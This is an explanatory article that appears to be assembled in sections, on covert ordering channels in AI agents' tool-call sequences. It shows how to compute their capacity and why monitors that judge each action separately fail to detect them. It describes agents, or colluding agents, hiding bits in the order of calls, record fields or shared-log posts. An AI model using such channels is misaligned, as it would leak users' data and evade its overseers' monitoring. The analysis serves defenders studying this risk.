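# Ordering and permutation channels in sequences of agent actions

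## What does it mean to send information through order?

An ordering channel hides information in the order of events without changing the events themselves. Suppose an agent, a program that carries out a task through a series of actions and is usually built on a language model, has to read files A, B and C before writing a report on them. The files don't depend on each other, so the agent can read them in any of six orders (ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB or CBA). Each read is legitimate, and the agent can complete the task in any order. But its choice of order can carry log2(6) ≈ 2.58 bits of information to someone who sees the order and knows how to interpret it.

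A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Two bits can distinguish four possibilities and three bits can distinguish eight, so distinguishing six takes between two and three bits. An agent could send two whole bits by using only four of the six orders, or five whole bits over two such tasks, which together offer 36 combinations. Each order is a permutation of the files, and a permutation of n distinct items with no constraints can carry up to log2(n!) bits.

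Each read in the example is a tool call, which is one request by the agent to an outside function. The permutation appears in the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's actions in one task.

### Sender, receiver and monitor

The sender is whoever determines the order, usually the agent. The receiver is whoever reads a message from that order, such as a person with access to the logs, a second agent, or the operator of the server that gets the requests. The monitor is a person or program between them that watches the actions and tries to detect or stop hidden communication.

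A sender can send information without intending to. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that browse the web on a user's behalf. They found that a website's operator could work out private details of the user's request from the ordinary browsing decisions the agent made while only trying to do its task.

To read an ordering channel, the receiver must be able to observe the sequence of actions. A server that holds all three files can do this, but one that holds only file B receives a single request and so has no order to read. If the agent issues its calls in parallel, they may also arrive in a different order from the one in which it sent them.

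The receiver also needs a reference order, which both sides treat as the starting point. If that order is alphabetical and both sides number the six permutations in dictionary order, BAC is number three. A receiver who started from C, B, A instead (say, because C is the smallest file) would read the same trace as number four. Without some agreement on the reference order, the receiver can see that B came first but can't tell what that means.

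Computer networks have the same requirement. Wendzel (2019), in *Protocol-independent Detection of "Messaging Ordering" Network Covert Channels*, describes a sender and receiver who agree on a code in advance and then communicate by changing the order of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. The method works only with protocols that number their packets, because the receiver must be able to tell that the third packet to arrive is packet number four. An agent's file reads can be told apart by their file names, but swapping two identical requests would convey no information.

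### The confinement problem

This worry is much older than language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it did not pass the data to the program's owner. Access controls are not enough. The program could write the data to a file for its owner to collect later, or encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see. It could also vary how heavily it used the machine, which another program running at the same time could detect from the machine's performance. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel, because it uses something "not intended for information transfer at all".

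On that strict reading, the order of tool calls might not qualify as a covert channel. A tool call is meant to carry information outside, much like the bill, which Lampson classed among the "legitimate channels" that a program can misuse.

The term has since widened. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US National Computer Security Center, uses the Defense Department's definition, which covers any channel that lets a process transfer information in breach of the system's security policy. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, prefers the term "information hiding" when two parties are allowed to communicate and one of them hides extra data in the permitted content. He adds that people who did this with network packets said "covert channel" mostly because the other term did not exist yet. The broad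 sense, a way of passing information through something not meant for communication, fits the present case well enough, because the order of the calls is not meant to communicate anything, even though the calls themselves are.

Under the Defense Department's definition, an ordering channel is covert only if it violates a policy. If two agents may say whatever they like to each other, the order of their messages might still carry information, but this breaks no rule, and the agents have little reason to communicate that way.

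Lampson also proposed a remedy he called masking, in which the customer, not the untrusted program, determines everything that goes into the channel. For an ordering channel, someone other than the agent would set the order. He expected enforcement to take a lot of resources in some cases. For customers who can accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding alternative of limiting the channel's capacity, the largest number of bits it can carry.

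### Order, pauses and choice

The order of an agent's actions is distinct from the length of the pauses between them. Suppose the agent reads files A, B and C at one-second intervals, and on another day reads them in the same order but waits nine seconds before C. The change in pauses could carry a message, but the order is the same both times. Wendzel notes that the size of the gaps between packets is likewise irrelevant to an ordering channel. He still classes ordering as a timing channel because moving a packet from third place to first also changes when it appears, though the receiver doesn't need a clock to read the order.

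In an old example from operating systems, the receiver only needs to see which of two disk requests finishes first. In the patent *System and method for reducing storage channels in disk systems*, Karger, Mason and colleagues describe a disk that serves requests as its arm sweeps past them, regardless of the order they came in. The arm rests at track 55. A program with access to secrets requests track 53 or track 57, which moves the arm one way or the other. A spy program then requests tracks 52 and 58 and checks which request finishes first. There are two possible orders, so the spy gets one bit. The patent treats this as a storage channel, meaning one that works through the state of a shared resource, though Millen jokes that it was either a timing channel with a storage exploitation or the reverse.

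Order is also distinct from the choice of which actions to take. If the agent reads file D instead of file C, it changes the set of actions, and that can carry a message too. *AgentMark* (2026) uses this legitimately, hiding bits in an agent's decisions so that a provider can later prove where a log came from. In its worked example, an agent helping to buy a ticket can search, book, pay, check in or modify, and its choice at that step carries two bits. In a pure ordering channel, all traces contain exactly the same actions and differ only in their order.

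Both signals can be present at once, and then their capacities add. An agent that reads three of ten files can pick 120 different sets and read each in six orders, which makes 720 possible traces.

- The choice of files carries log2(120) = 6.91 bits.
- The order of the chosen files carries log2(6) = 2.58 bits.
- Together they carry log2(720) = 9.49 bits.

A defender who dictates which files the agent reads removes the larger part and leaves the 2.58 bits untouched.

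Liang and colleagues compared order, pauses and choice in a test where the website's operator had to identify which of four possibilities matched what the agent was looking for. Among the trials that produced any signal, the operator was right 93.8% of the time using choice, 67.9% using order and 58.6% using pauses. The order test took about three requests per attempt, and three requests can be arranged in six orders, enough to distinguish four possibilities. Order was less reliable because agents varied their plans and requests overtook one another, while pauses were less reliable because network delays varied. These figures may not apply to a sender and receiver who had agreed on a code, because the agents in this test were following cues on a web page.

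### Between actions, inside an action, between senders

In the three-file example, the agent sends information through the order of its actions, but it can also use the order of items within a single action. Tool calls often contain lists or records with named fields (keys), and the order of these items often makes no difference to the program that receives them. The five keywords in a search request can be arranged in 120 ways, so their order can carry 6.9 bits. That is more than twice what the order of the three file reads can carry, and the trace counts the request as one action.

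Recent work on defending agents treats ordering as a real concern. Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, describes a planning assistant that must use a tool, a priority and a decision as the keys of a record it produces at every turn. If the system accepts the keys in any order, two colluding agents can encode hidden bits in the order with no obvious loss of usefulness. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) lists several ways to hide data in what an agent sends out, including invisible characters, lookalike letters and the order of elements in a structured message. The technique is older in web and network formats. Wendzel, Caviglione and colleagues (2025), in *A Generic Taxonomy for Steganography Methods*, collect cases such as the order of header lines in a web request and the order of attributes in an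 HTML tag.

Order can also arise between messages from different senders, as when several agents post to a shared log. No single agent controls the whole sequence, but an agent that posts once among k messages from others can choose any of k + 1 positions. This lets it send log2(k + 1) bits if it can predict when the others will post. With three other messages, it can send two bits. Agents that cooperate can send more because together they can set the entire order.

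This last case is hard to monitor. Wendzel notes that a network channel could be split over several flows (streams of packets between two machines), and suggests that a detector that examines one flow at a time might still find it. That seems right if each flow contains some reordering. But if the message is encoded only in which agent posted first, each agent's trace looks normal on its own, and the monitor has to compare traces to detect it.

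### Order among the hiding patterns

Researchers who study hidden communication in networks sort the techniques into "hiding patterns", which describe how a method works independently of any particular protocol. *Combining Different Existing Methods for Describing Steganography Hiding Methods* (2025) dates the idea to 2015, when the taxonomy covered only networks. A later version covers all of steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking material.

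The network version of the taxonomy, the Information Hiding Patterns Project's *Network Covert Channel Taxonomy*, has separate entries for the order of packets and the order of elements within a packet. In the first, "Message Ordering", the sender imposes an artificial order on a given number of packets. The second is called "Sequence". The taxonomy's main division is between timing channels, which include Message Ordering, and storage channels, which include Sequence, although permutations are counted the same way in both entries. Wendzel and colleagues changed these categories in the generic version, which classifies channels mainly by whether the sender alters an item's value, the number of items or an item's position.

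| What the sender varies | Network taxonomy | Generic taxonomy (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of messages | Message Ordering (timing) | mostly Element Positioning |
| Order inside a message | Sequence (storage) | Element Positioning |
| Pauses between messages | Inter-packet Times (timing) | Element Positioning |
| Number of elements in a message | Number of Elements (storage) | Element Enumeration |
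| Value of a field | Value Modulation (storage) | State/Value Modulation |

The "mostly" is there because reordering packets can also involve rewriting their sequence numbers, which counts as changing a value.

An agent's tool calls do not fit neatly into the older scheme. Their closest relative in the network list is probably the order of commands in the File Transfer Protocol, an old system for moving files between computers. The project cites that work under Sequence, although Message Ordering sounds like the obvious category for tool calls. The generic scheme avoids the problem by putting both categories under positioning, but this groups order with pauses. That is a fairly serious drawback for a defender, because enforcing a fixed order removes the signal carried by order but not the one carried by pauses.

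In the network entry, Message Ordering is "protocol-aware", and this feature does carry over well to agents. The sender has to understand the protocol to rearrange its packets, whereas anyone can delay a packet without knowing the protocol. Similarly, to reorder its actions without spoiling the task, an agent has to know which of them commute, that is, give the same result in either order. Reading a file and editing it do not commute, because the edit can change what the read returns.

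### Why judging each action misses the channel

Many monitors classify each action separately (for example, as "reads a permitted file") and then allow it or raise an alarm. Suppose such a monitor flags a trace whenever any single verdict is bad. Rearranging the actions changes none of the verdicts, so it cannot change the outcome. All six orders of the three files produce three approvals, so the monitor's output contains no information about which order the agent picked, however good the monitor is at judging individual actions.

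Counting does not help either, because the counts stay the same. Even a monitor that logs its labels in sequence may fail to distinguish the six cases, because each one produces "file read, file read, file read". To tell them apart, it would have to record which file was read at each step.

Experiments by Liang and colleagues offer some indirect support. They tested their method against four existing defences for agents, which between them filter content, check actions against the user's task and track where sensitive data goes. They measured success with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of the private information the method recovered with how much of what it recovered was correct. The score averaged 0.89 for users' queries, and none of the defences lowered the score by more than 0.03. The method relied mainly on choice, so this is not a test of order. But a different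 choice produces a different request, which a filter could in principle notice, while changing only the order leaves the requests the same.

A monitor that records the full sequence can still miss the signal, because BAC is an ordinary order for reading three files. To find it suspicious, the monitor needs some idea of the order the agent would have used if it had nothing to hide.

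## How many bits can the order of n items carry?

An agent can read three files in six orders because it has three choices for the first read, two for the second and one for the last. With n files it has n choices for the first read, n − 1 for the second and so on down to one, and multiplying these gives n! (n factorial) orders. Since b bits can distinguish 2^b possibilities, the order of n files can carry log2(n!) bits.

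The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the bits from each choice add up to the total. With ten files, the first choice carries log2(10), or about 3.3 bits, the ninth carries one bit, and the tenth carries none because only one file remains.

Factorials soon become too large to work with directly. Stirling's approximation, a standard formula for large factorials, replaces n! with √(2πn) × (n/e)^n, where e is about 2.718. In bits this becomes:

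log2(n!) ≈ n log2(n) − 1.443n + ½ log2(2πn)

For ten items the three terms are 33.22, −14.43 and 2.99, which add up to 21.78 bits, compared with the exact figure of 21.79. Dividing by n gives roughly log2(n) − 1.44 bits per item, plus a remainder that shrinks as the list gets longer. Doubling the number of items therefore raises the number of bits per item by about one.

| Items (n) | Number of orders | log2(n!) in bits | Bits per item | log2(n) − 1.44 |
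|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 4.6 | 1.15 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 21.8 | 2.18 | 1.88 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 61.1 | 3.05 | 2.88 |
| 52 | 8.1 × 10^67 | 225.6 | 4.34 | 4.26 |
| 100 | 9.3 × 10^157 | 524.8 | 5.25 | 5.20 |

The short formula gives only half the true value for four items but comes within 1% for 100. The order of 20 file reads can encode seven eight-bit characters, and the order of 35 items can encode a 128-bit encryption key.

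### Turning an order into a number

An auditor who wants to compare or decode traces needs a way to number the possible orders. The 24 orders of four files are easy to list, but 20 files have too many. The Lehmer code makes the list unnecessary. It gives each item a digit equal to the number of later items in the trace that precede it in the reference order.

Suppose the reference order is alphabetical and the trace shows that an agent read C, then A, D and B. The digit at each step is the number of unread files that come alphabetically before the one the agent read.

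| File read | Unread files at that point | Digit | Place value | Digit × place value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A, B, C, D | 2 | 3! = 6 | 12 |
| A | A, B, D | 0 | 2! = 2 | 0 |
| D | B, D | 1 | 1! = 1 | 1 |
| B | B | 0 | 0! = 1 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 13, so this is order number 13 on a scale from 0 to 23. The place values are factorials instead of powers of ten, a scheme called the factorial number system. Each unit of the first digit is worth six because the remaining three files can follow in six ways, so skipping A and B skips twelve orders. The numbering follows dictionary order but starts at zero, so BAC, the third of the six orders of three files, is number 2.

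To go from 13 back to the order, divide by the same place values in turn:

1. 13 divided by 6 is 2, remainder 1. Pass over two files and take C.
2. 1 divided by 2 is 0, remainder 1. Pass over none of A, B and D, and take A.
3. 1 divided by 1 is 1, remainder 0. Pass over B and take D.
4. Only B is left.

In binary, 13 is 1101, so the trace could stand for those four bits. Four bits cover only the numbers 0 to 15, so a sender who always encodes exactly four bits this way leaves eight orders unused, including all six that begin with D.

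An auditor can use the digits even without a message to decode. Their sum is the number of pairs that are out of reference order, which is 3 here because C comes before A and B, and D comes before B. If all orders are equally likely, the digits are also statistically independent, so an auditor with many ten-item traces can tally each digit separately. This takes 54 counts instead of one for each of the 3,628,800 possible orders, but it can miss patterns that appear only in combinations of digits.

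An auditor can use the numbering without knowing the sender's reference order. Any reference order gives each ordering of the files its own number, so the auditor can measure how often each ordering occurs and how varied the traces are.

### Repeated items and short blocks

Swapping two identical items doesn't change the visible order, so n! overcounts the distinguishable orders when items repeat. If one item occurs k1 times, another k2 times and so on, the number of distinguishable orders is the multinomial coefficient, n!/(k1! k2! ...).

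Popovski and Utkovski (2012), in *Protocol Coding through Reordering of User Resources, Part I*, apply this count to a channel that isn't meant to be secret. In their scheme, a mobile base station uses the order of its packets to send extra messages to simple devices, such as sensors, that can read the address on each packet but not its contents. If the station has two packets for Alice and one for Bob, the device can distinguish three orders, which carry log2(3) = 1.58 bits. If all three packets are for Alice, there is only one distinguishable order, which carries no information. The capacity changes from one group of packets to the next because it depends on how the ordinary traffic is addressed. For groups of four packets, each equally likely to go to Alice or Bob, it averages 1.97 bits.

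Whether two items count as identical depends on what the receiver can see. Suppose an agent makes ten different calls, consisting of five reads, three searches and two writes, which can occur in any order. A receiver with the full log can distinguish 10! = 3,628,800 orders, for a capacity of 21.8 bits. If the receiver sees only the type of each call, it can distinguish 10!/(5! 3! 2!) = 2,520 orders, and the capacity falls to 11.3 bits.

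Splitting a sequence into short blocks also reduces the total, because items can't move between blocks. Wendzel gives the example of a transfer of 2,000 packets. Split into 500 blocks of four, the packets can carry 500 × log2(4!) = 2,292.5 bits. With blocks of five, they can carry 2,762.8 bits. A sender who could reorder all 2,000 packets as one sequence could send about 19,053 bits, but the receiver might have to wait for the whole transfer before reading any of them.

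Splitting eight items into two fixed blocks of four reduces the capacity of their order from 15.3 bits to 9.2. The lost 6.1 bits equal log2(70), because fixing the blocks removes the choice of which four items go in the first block, and there are 70 ways to make that choice.

An agent that performs many short tasks is like a sender using short blocks. If each task includes four reads that can occur in any order, a single trace carries at most about 4.585 bits, but 500 tasks can carry about 2,292.5 bits. A defender who limits the bits per trace therefore also needs to consider how many traces the same receiver can collect.

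### Limits on how far items can move

Sometimes an item can move only a short distance from its usual place, for example because a long delay would disrupt the connection. In *Steganographic Communication in Ordered Channels*, Chakinala, Kumarasubramanian and colleagues model this by requiring that every item end up within k places of where it started.

With k = 1, the only possible changes are swaps between neighbours. The last item either stays put, leaving n − 1 items to arrange, or swaps with the one before it, leaving n − 2. The number of orders for n items is therefore the sum of the numbers for n − 1 and n − 2. These are the Fibonacci numbers 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, with 89 orders for ten items. Ten items then carry log2(89), or about 6.5 bits, instead of the 21.8 bits they carry when any order is allowed.

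This is still more than fixed blocks allow. Swapping only within five fixed pairs keeps every item within one place of its start, but gives just 2^5 = 32 orders. The one-place rule also allows swaps between neighboring pairs, such as the second item with the third.

Counting the orders becomes harder for larger k, but Chakinala and colleagues proved that, in long sequences, each additional item multiplies the number of orders by a factor that approaches (2k + 1)/e as k grows. In bits per item, that is log2(2k + 1) − 1.44. This is the expression for an unrestricted list with n replaced by 2k + 1, the number of places an item can reach. The capacity per item therefore stops growing with the length of the list. If items can move up to ten places, each carries about three bits, whether there are 1,000 items or a million.

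They also consider a sender that stores arriving items in a buffer of at most k items and can release any of them next. This gives k^(n−k) × k! orders when n is larger than k. This model may better describe an agent that receives requests one at a time and can keep only a few pending. These orders can be numbered using Lehmer arithmetic with at most k choices at each step, which is the same as the ordinary Lehmer method when the buffer can hold every item. If the buffer is a stack, so that only the newest item can leave, fewer orders are possible for the same buffer size.

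| Limit on ten distinct items | Orders | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| Stack with room for all ten | 16,796 | 14.0 |
| Buffer of three | 13,122 | 13.7 |
| Buffer of two | 512 | 9.0 |
| No item moves more than one place | 89 | 6.5 |
| Swaps only within five fixed pairs | 32 | 5.0 |

Allowing more orders can reduce the number of bits sent per second. Chakinala and colleagues simulated the one-, two- and three-place rules on TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, which slows down when too many packets arrive out of order. The hidden messages averaged 8.21 bits per second with a limit of one place, 11.42 with two and 3.54 with three. At three places, the loss of speed outweighed the extra capacity. The exact figures depend on an old version of TCP and a simulated network of 50 machines.

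### The same count in data compression

A list records both which items are present and what order they are in. If the order doesn't matter, data compression can save up to log2(n!) bits by storing the items as a set instead.

*Random Permutation Codes* (Severo, 2024) explains how a program could recover this space by storing all the items but one and using their order to identify the last. Suppose the set has eleven numbers from the first million. Ten of them can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, more than enough to indicate which of the 999,990 remaining numbers is the eleventh. This is an ordering channel, though not a covert one, and its sender is the program that writes the file and its receiver is the program that reads it.

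Severo, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *Lossless Compression of Vector IDs for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, measured the saving in databases used to find similar images. These databases divide their entries into groups and keep a list of entry numbers for each group, whose order doesn't affect the search. With a million entries in 256 groups, the average list has about 3,900 numbers. Each number takes 20 bits when stored separately, but took about 9.4 bits after compression.

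The formula predicts almost exactly this result. A number between one and a million needs 19.9 bits, and order accounts for log2(3,900) − 1.44 = 10.5 of them, which leaves 9.4. The paper's headline claim of sevenfold compression is relative to software that stores every number in 64 bits. Removing the order accounts for only a factor of about two. For some very short lists, the method needed slightly more than 20 bits per number because it used more extra bits to start up than it saved by removing the order.

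The number of bits in the order doesn't depend on the size of the items. Severo, Townsend and colleagues (2021), in *Compressing Multisets with Large Alphabets using Bits-Back Coding*, compressed 10,000 images of handwritten digits, whose order holds about 118,000 bits. Leaving out the order saved 7.6% when the images were pure black and white, but only about 1.5% when they were greyscale and took up more space. For a defender, the volume of data an agent sends is therefore a poor guide to how much the order of the items could carry.

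The same paper counts order at two levels, which is useful for tool calls. It treats a collection of records in JSON, a common text format with named fields, as an unordered set of unordered sets. The capacity is log2 of the number of ways to order the records, plus log2 of the number of ways to order the fields within each record. Ten tool calls that can go in any order carry 21.8 bits. If each call also has five fields that can go in any order, the fields add 69.1 bits, or 6.9 per call, for a total of 90.9. More than three quarters of the capacity is then in the order of the fields, which a monitor that checks only the sequence of calls would miss.

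The order of a set can also take more bits to send than the set. In a blockchain network, each computer keeps a pool of pending transactions and has to find out which ones a new block contains. *Graphene*, a 2019 paper by Ozisik, Levine and colleagues, describes a compact way to send this selection. In one of its simulations, a block contains 2,000 of the 3,000 transactions in the receiver's pool. Identifying that set takes at least 2,749 bits, the logarithm of the number of possible selections. But the receiver checks the block against a code computed from the transactions in sequence, so it also needs their order. If any order is possible, sending the order takes another 19,053 bits, almost seven times as many. Compact Blocks, an older protocol, sends six bytes for each transaction in the block, or 96,000 bits.

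### Why log2(n!) is an upper bound

A sender reaches log2(n!) bits only by using every order equally often. If an agent with ten files uses alphabetical order in half of its traces and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining orders, the average information per trace falls from 21.8 bits to 11.9. A sender that wants to resemble an agent with ordinary habits has to accept this kind of reduction.

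The figure also assumes that one receiver sees every request. If ten files are split across three servers holding four, three and three of them, the requests to each server can come in 24, 6 and 6 possible orders, which together carry 9.8 bits. The other 12.0 bits are in how the three sequences interleave, and the servers' operators can recover them only by comparing request times. If requests can arrive out of order, the capacity may be lower still, because the sender must avoid orders that the receiver could confuse.

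Finally, an ordering can carry the full log2(n!) bits only if every order is possible. Ten unrelated file reads can meet this condition, but an agent that must search for a file before reading it, and read it before editing it, has fewer orders to choose from.

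## How much do dependencies between actions reduce that number?

Suppose an agent has to read three files, edit each one after reading it, and run the project's tests after all the edits. If it could take these seven actions in any order, it would have 7! = 5,040 orders to choose from, enough to carry 12.3 bits. Only 90 of those orders satisfy the dependencies, which reduces the capacity to log2(90), or about 6.5 bits.

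A dependency is a requirement that one action come before another. The dependencies in a task form a partial order P, which fixes the order of some pairs of actions (read A comes before edit A) and leaves other pairs open (read A and read B). A linear extension of P is a complete ordering of the actions that respects every dependency. If P has e(P) linear extensions, the order of the actions can carry at most log2 e(P) bits. With no dependencies, e(P) equals n! for n actions, so the limit is log2(n!) bits, the same as for an unrestricted list.

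### Where the 90 comes from

In this task each read leads to one edit and each edit leads to the tests, so the dependencies form a tree with the tests at its root. The subtree of an action consists of the action itself and everything that must come before it. For any tree, the number of valid orders is n! divided by the product of the subtree sizes.

| Action | What its subtree contains | Size |
|---|---|---|
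| Run the tests | All seven actions | 7 |
| Edit A, B or C | The edit and the read before it | 2 each |
| Read A, B or C | Only the read | 1 each |

The product is 7 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 56, and 5,040/56 = 90.

Suppose we shuffle the seven actions at random. The tests come last with probability 1/7, and each of the three edits comes after its own read with probability 1/2. These four events are independent, because whether the tests come last doesn't affect the relative order of the other six actions, and the order of one read and edit doesn't affect the order of another pair. A random order is therefore valid with probability 1/7 × (1/2)³ = 1/56.

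In bits, the divisions become subtractions. Requiring the tests to come last removes log2(7) = 2.8 bits, and requiring each read to come before its edit removes exactly one bit per file, for a total of 5.8. With ten files there would be 21 actions, and the same kinds of dependency would remove 14.4 of 65.5 bits. The share of capacity lost falls from almost half to less than a quarter, so dependencies like these limit longer tasks less.

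The formula is exact only for trees and collections of separate trees. *Hook inequalities* (2019) describes a result, proposed by the mathematician Richard Stanley, that the same calculation gives a lower bound on the number of orderings for any partial order. Suppose the agent must also read a style guide before making any of its edits. Three actions then depend directly on the guide, so the dependencies no longer form a tree. Each edit has two actions before it, and the calculation gives 8!/(8 × 3 × 3 × 3), or about 187 orderings, for a lower bound of 7.5 bits. The true number is 288, which gives a capacity of 8.2 bits.

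### Two bounds that need no exact count

An analyst can get another lower bound by dividing the task into stages so that the actions within each stage don't depend on each other. The example has three reads, then three edits, then the tests. The agent can order the actions within each stage freely, which gives 3! × 3! × 1! = 36 valid orders, or 5.2 bits. The count leaves out every order in which the agent edits one file before it has read all the others.

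For an upper bound, the analyst divides the actions into chains, within which the dependencies fix the order completely. One such division is:

- read A, edit A, run the tests
- read B, edit B
- read C, edit C

The order within each chain is fixed, so a sequence is determined by which of the seven positions each chain occupies. There are 7!/(3! × 2! × 2!) = 210 ways to assign the positions, or 7.7 bits. This bound is higher than the true count because some of those assignments would run the tests before the edits to B or C. As *Asymptotics of the number of standard Young tableaux of skew shape* (2016) points out, any division into chains gives a valid bound, so the analyst doesn't have to find the best one.

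The same work compares this with the simpler bound m^n, where m is the width of the partial order, meaning the size of the largest group of actions with no dependencies among them. Here the width is three, so the bound is 3^7 = 2,187 orders, or 11.1 bits, which is much looser. But the simple bound also limits each action to log2(m) bits, so a task of width three can't exceed 1.58 bits per action, however long it is. In an unrestricted list, the capacity per item keeps growing as the list gets longer.

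*The bounds for the number of linear extensions* (2020) analyses a lower bound based on covering the actions with stages and an upper bound based on covering them with chains. It finds that the gap between them in bits can grow slightly faster than the number of actions, n, though its share of log2(n!) shrinks toward zero. The bounds therefore give good accuracy for a loosely constrained task, but are less helpful when dependencies have already removed most of the log2(n!) bits.

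### Building a count from parts

Two rules give the exact number for many common tasks. If every action in one part of a task must precede every action in another, the number of valid orders is the product of the numbers of valid orders for the two parts. If the parts are independent, the agent can also interleave them, so that product is multiplied by the number of ways to choose which positions in the sequence go to the first part.

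*Approximate Counting of Linear Extensions in Practice* (Talvitie and Koivisto, 2024) calls these series and parallel composition. In the example, files A and B each have a fixed read-edit sequence, and these two sequences can interleave in 6 ways. File C's read and edit then take two of six positions, which can be chosen in 15 ways. The tests always come last and add no choice, so the total is again 6 × 15 = 90.

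The two rules show how much depends on the arrangement of the dependencies. Each task below has twelve actions.

| Dependencies among twelve actions | Valid orders | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 479,001,600 | 28.8 |
| Six separate pairs | 7,484,400 | 22.8 |
| Two stages of six | 518,400 | 19.0 |
| Three separate chains of four | 34,650 | 15.1 |
| Four stages of three | 1,296 | 10.3 |
| Two separate chains of six | 924 | 9.9 |
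| One chain of twelve | 1 | 0 |

Three chains of four actions and four stages of three actions both have width three, but the chains leave 4.7 more bits because the agent can work ahead on one chain without advancing the others.

### Counting over sets of completed actions

When dependencies can't be split up this neatly, an analyst can count the valid orders with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. The possible continuations depend only on which actions the agent has completed, not on their order, so the program needs one entry for each valid set of completed actions. In the example, each of the three files is unread, read or edited, which gives 27 sets, and the finished task brings the total to 28.

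The program starts with the empty set, which has one order, and works up to larger sets. For each larger set, it removes each action that could have come last, one at a time, and adds up the numbers of orders for the sets that remain. In the set where A and B have been edited and C has only been read, the last action was the edit to A (12 orders), the edit to B (12) or the read of C (6), so 30 orders lead to this set.

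| Actions completed | Valid sets | Orders so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 24 |
| 4 | 6 | 54 |
| 5 | 3 | 90 |
| 6 | 1 | 90 |
| 7 | 1 | 90 |

The last column stops growing after five actions because only one edit and the tests remain. Counting with sets saves little work for three files, but with ten files the program uses 59,050 sets to count about 2.4 × 10^15 orders.

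The program's running time depends on the number of valid sets. With no dependencies, all 2^n sets are valid and the program takes about n × 2^n steps, or 3 × 10^10 for 30 actions. It is much faster on a narrow task. If 100 actions form three separate chains of 33, 33 and 34, each valid set is determined by how far the agent has got in each chain, so there are 34 × 34 × 35 = 40,460 sets.

*Counting Linear Extensions of Sparse Posets* (Kangas, Hankala and colleagues, 2016) reduced the work further by splitting the remaining actions into independent parts whenever possible. How much this helps can depend heavily on the direction of the count. Removing the tests first leaves three independent pairs, and the interleaving rule completes the count, whereas removing the reads first leaves all the remaining actions connected through the tests. Kangas and colleagues tested their programs on random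 partial orders of 30 to 100 elements, with limits of 20 minutes and 30 gigabytes of memory for each, and their method beat the earlier recursive ones on every random test set. Talvitie and Koivisto put the practical limit for exact counting at around 60 elements.

### Why there is no fast general method

Brightwell and Winkler proved in 1991 that counting linear extensions is #P-complete. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains problems that ask how many solutions exist when a computer can quickly check any proposed solution, as it can check whether an order respects every dependency. A #P-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, so a fast method for counting linear extensions would also provide a fast way to count the solutions to many logic and scheduling puzzles. Most computer scientists don't expect such a method to exist.

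Counting the valid orderings remains #P-complete even when no dependency chain has more than two actions, as Dittmer and Pak (2020) proved in *Counting Linear Extensions of Restricted Posets*. An agent's task could easily take this form, with a group of reads followed by a group of edits that each depend on several of the reads.

*Counting Linear Extensions Faster than 2^n* (Oka, 2026) gives the first method whose worst-case time grows more slowly than 2^n for every partial order, answering a question open since 2013. The method saves work on interchangeable actions. For ten unrelated reads, the standard program stores 1,024 sets even though only the number of remaining reads matters. Oka's program selects a group of mutually independent actions and finds the deadline for each, which is the action it must precede. Once several of them are available with the same deadline, the program stores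 only how many are left.

Counting the orders often runs out of memory before it runs out of time. A method from the 1970s and 1980s avoids this by splitting each order in the middle and counting the two halves separately, without ever storing the full list of sets. After three actions in the seven-action example, the agent has either read all three files or edited one, read another and not touched the third. In the first case, the three reads can happen in 6 orders and leave 6 ways to finish, which gives 36 orders. The second case covers 6 possible sets of completed actions, each with 3 orders before the split and 3 after it, which gives 54. The total is 90, and the 36 from the first case equals the lower bound from stages.

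*Faster polynomial-space algorithms for poset problems* (Kozma and Tan, 2026) speeds up this approach. It sets aside the largest group of mutually independent actions, splits only the rest, and uses a formula to account for where the group can go back in.

| Method | Worst-case growth in time | Value at 40 actions | Growth in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dynamic programming | 2^n | 1.1 × 10^12 | 2^n |
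| Oka | 1.791^n | 1.3 × 10^10 | 1.791^n |
| Splitting in the middle | 4^n | 1.2 × 10^24 | Polynomial |
| Kozma and Tan | 2.829^n | 1.2 × 10^18 | Polynomial |

These figures leave out slower-growing factors, so they don't translate directly into running times. Both new results are about the worst case. For a typical agent task with long chains and few parallel branches, the older programs may already be fast enough.

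### Estimating the count by random sampling

A defender rarely needs the exact number of orders, because an estimate that is off by a factor of two changes the calculated capacity by only one bit. This makes random sampling an attractive way to estimate the number.

One approach estimates the number of valid orders by sampling them uniformly and measuring how often they begin with a particular action. In the example, 1/3 of the valid orders begin with read A. Of those, 2/5 have read B next, and 1/2 of that group then have read C. The fractions for the next two actions, edit A and edit B, are 1/3 and 1/2, and after that the order is fixed. Multiplying the five fractions gives 1/90, the probability of one particular order, so there are 90 orders. In a larger task, the sampler estimates each fraction.

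*An optimal (ε,δ)-approximation scheme for the mean of random variables* (2017) gives a sample count of roughly 2n² × ln(4/δ)/ε², where n is the number of actions, ε is the permitted relative error and δ is the probability of exceeding it. For 50 actions, estimating to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 2.2 million samples. Allowing an error of 50%, which is still within one bit, reduces this to about 88,000.

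Producing the samples takes most of the computation. Many samplers start from a valid order and repeatedly make small random changes, such as swapping neighbouring actions when no dependency forbids it, until the result no longer depends on the starting order. The proven upper limits on how long this takes are very large. *The Mixing of Markov Chains on Linear Extensions in Practice* (2017) reports that the process can finish much sooner on the kinds of partial order that arise in practice.

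Talvitie and Koivisto also tried removing some of the dependencies until exact counting became feasible. Without the rule that read C precedes edit C, the example has 180 orders. Half of those obey the missing rule, so an analyst who found that fraction by sampling could multiply it by 180 to recover the original count of 90. This method was often the fastest for tasks of moderate size, but a different sampling method did better on the largest ones.

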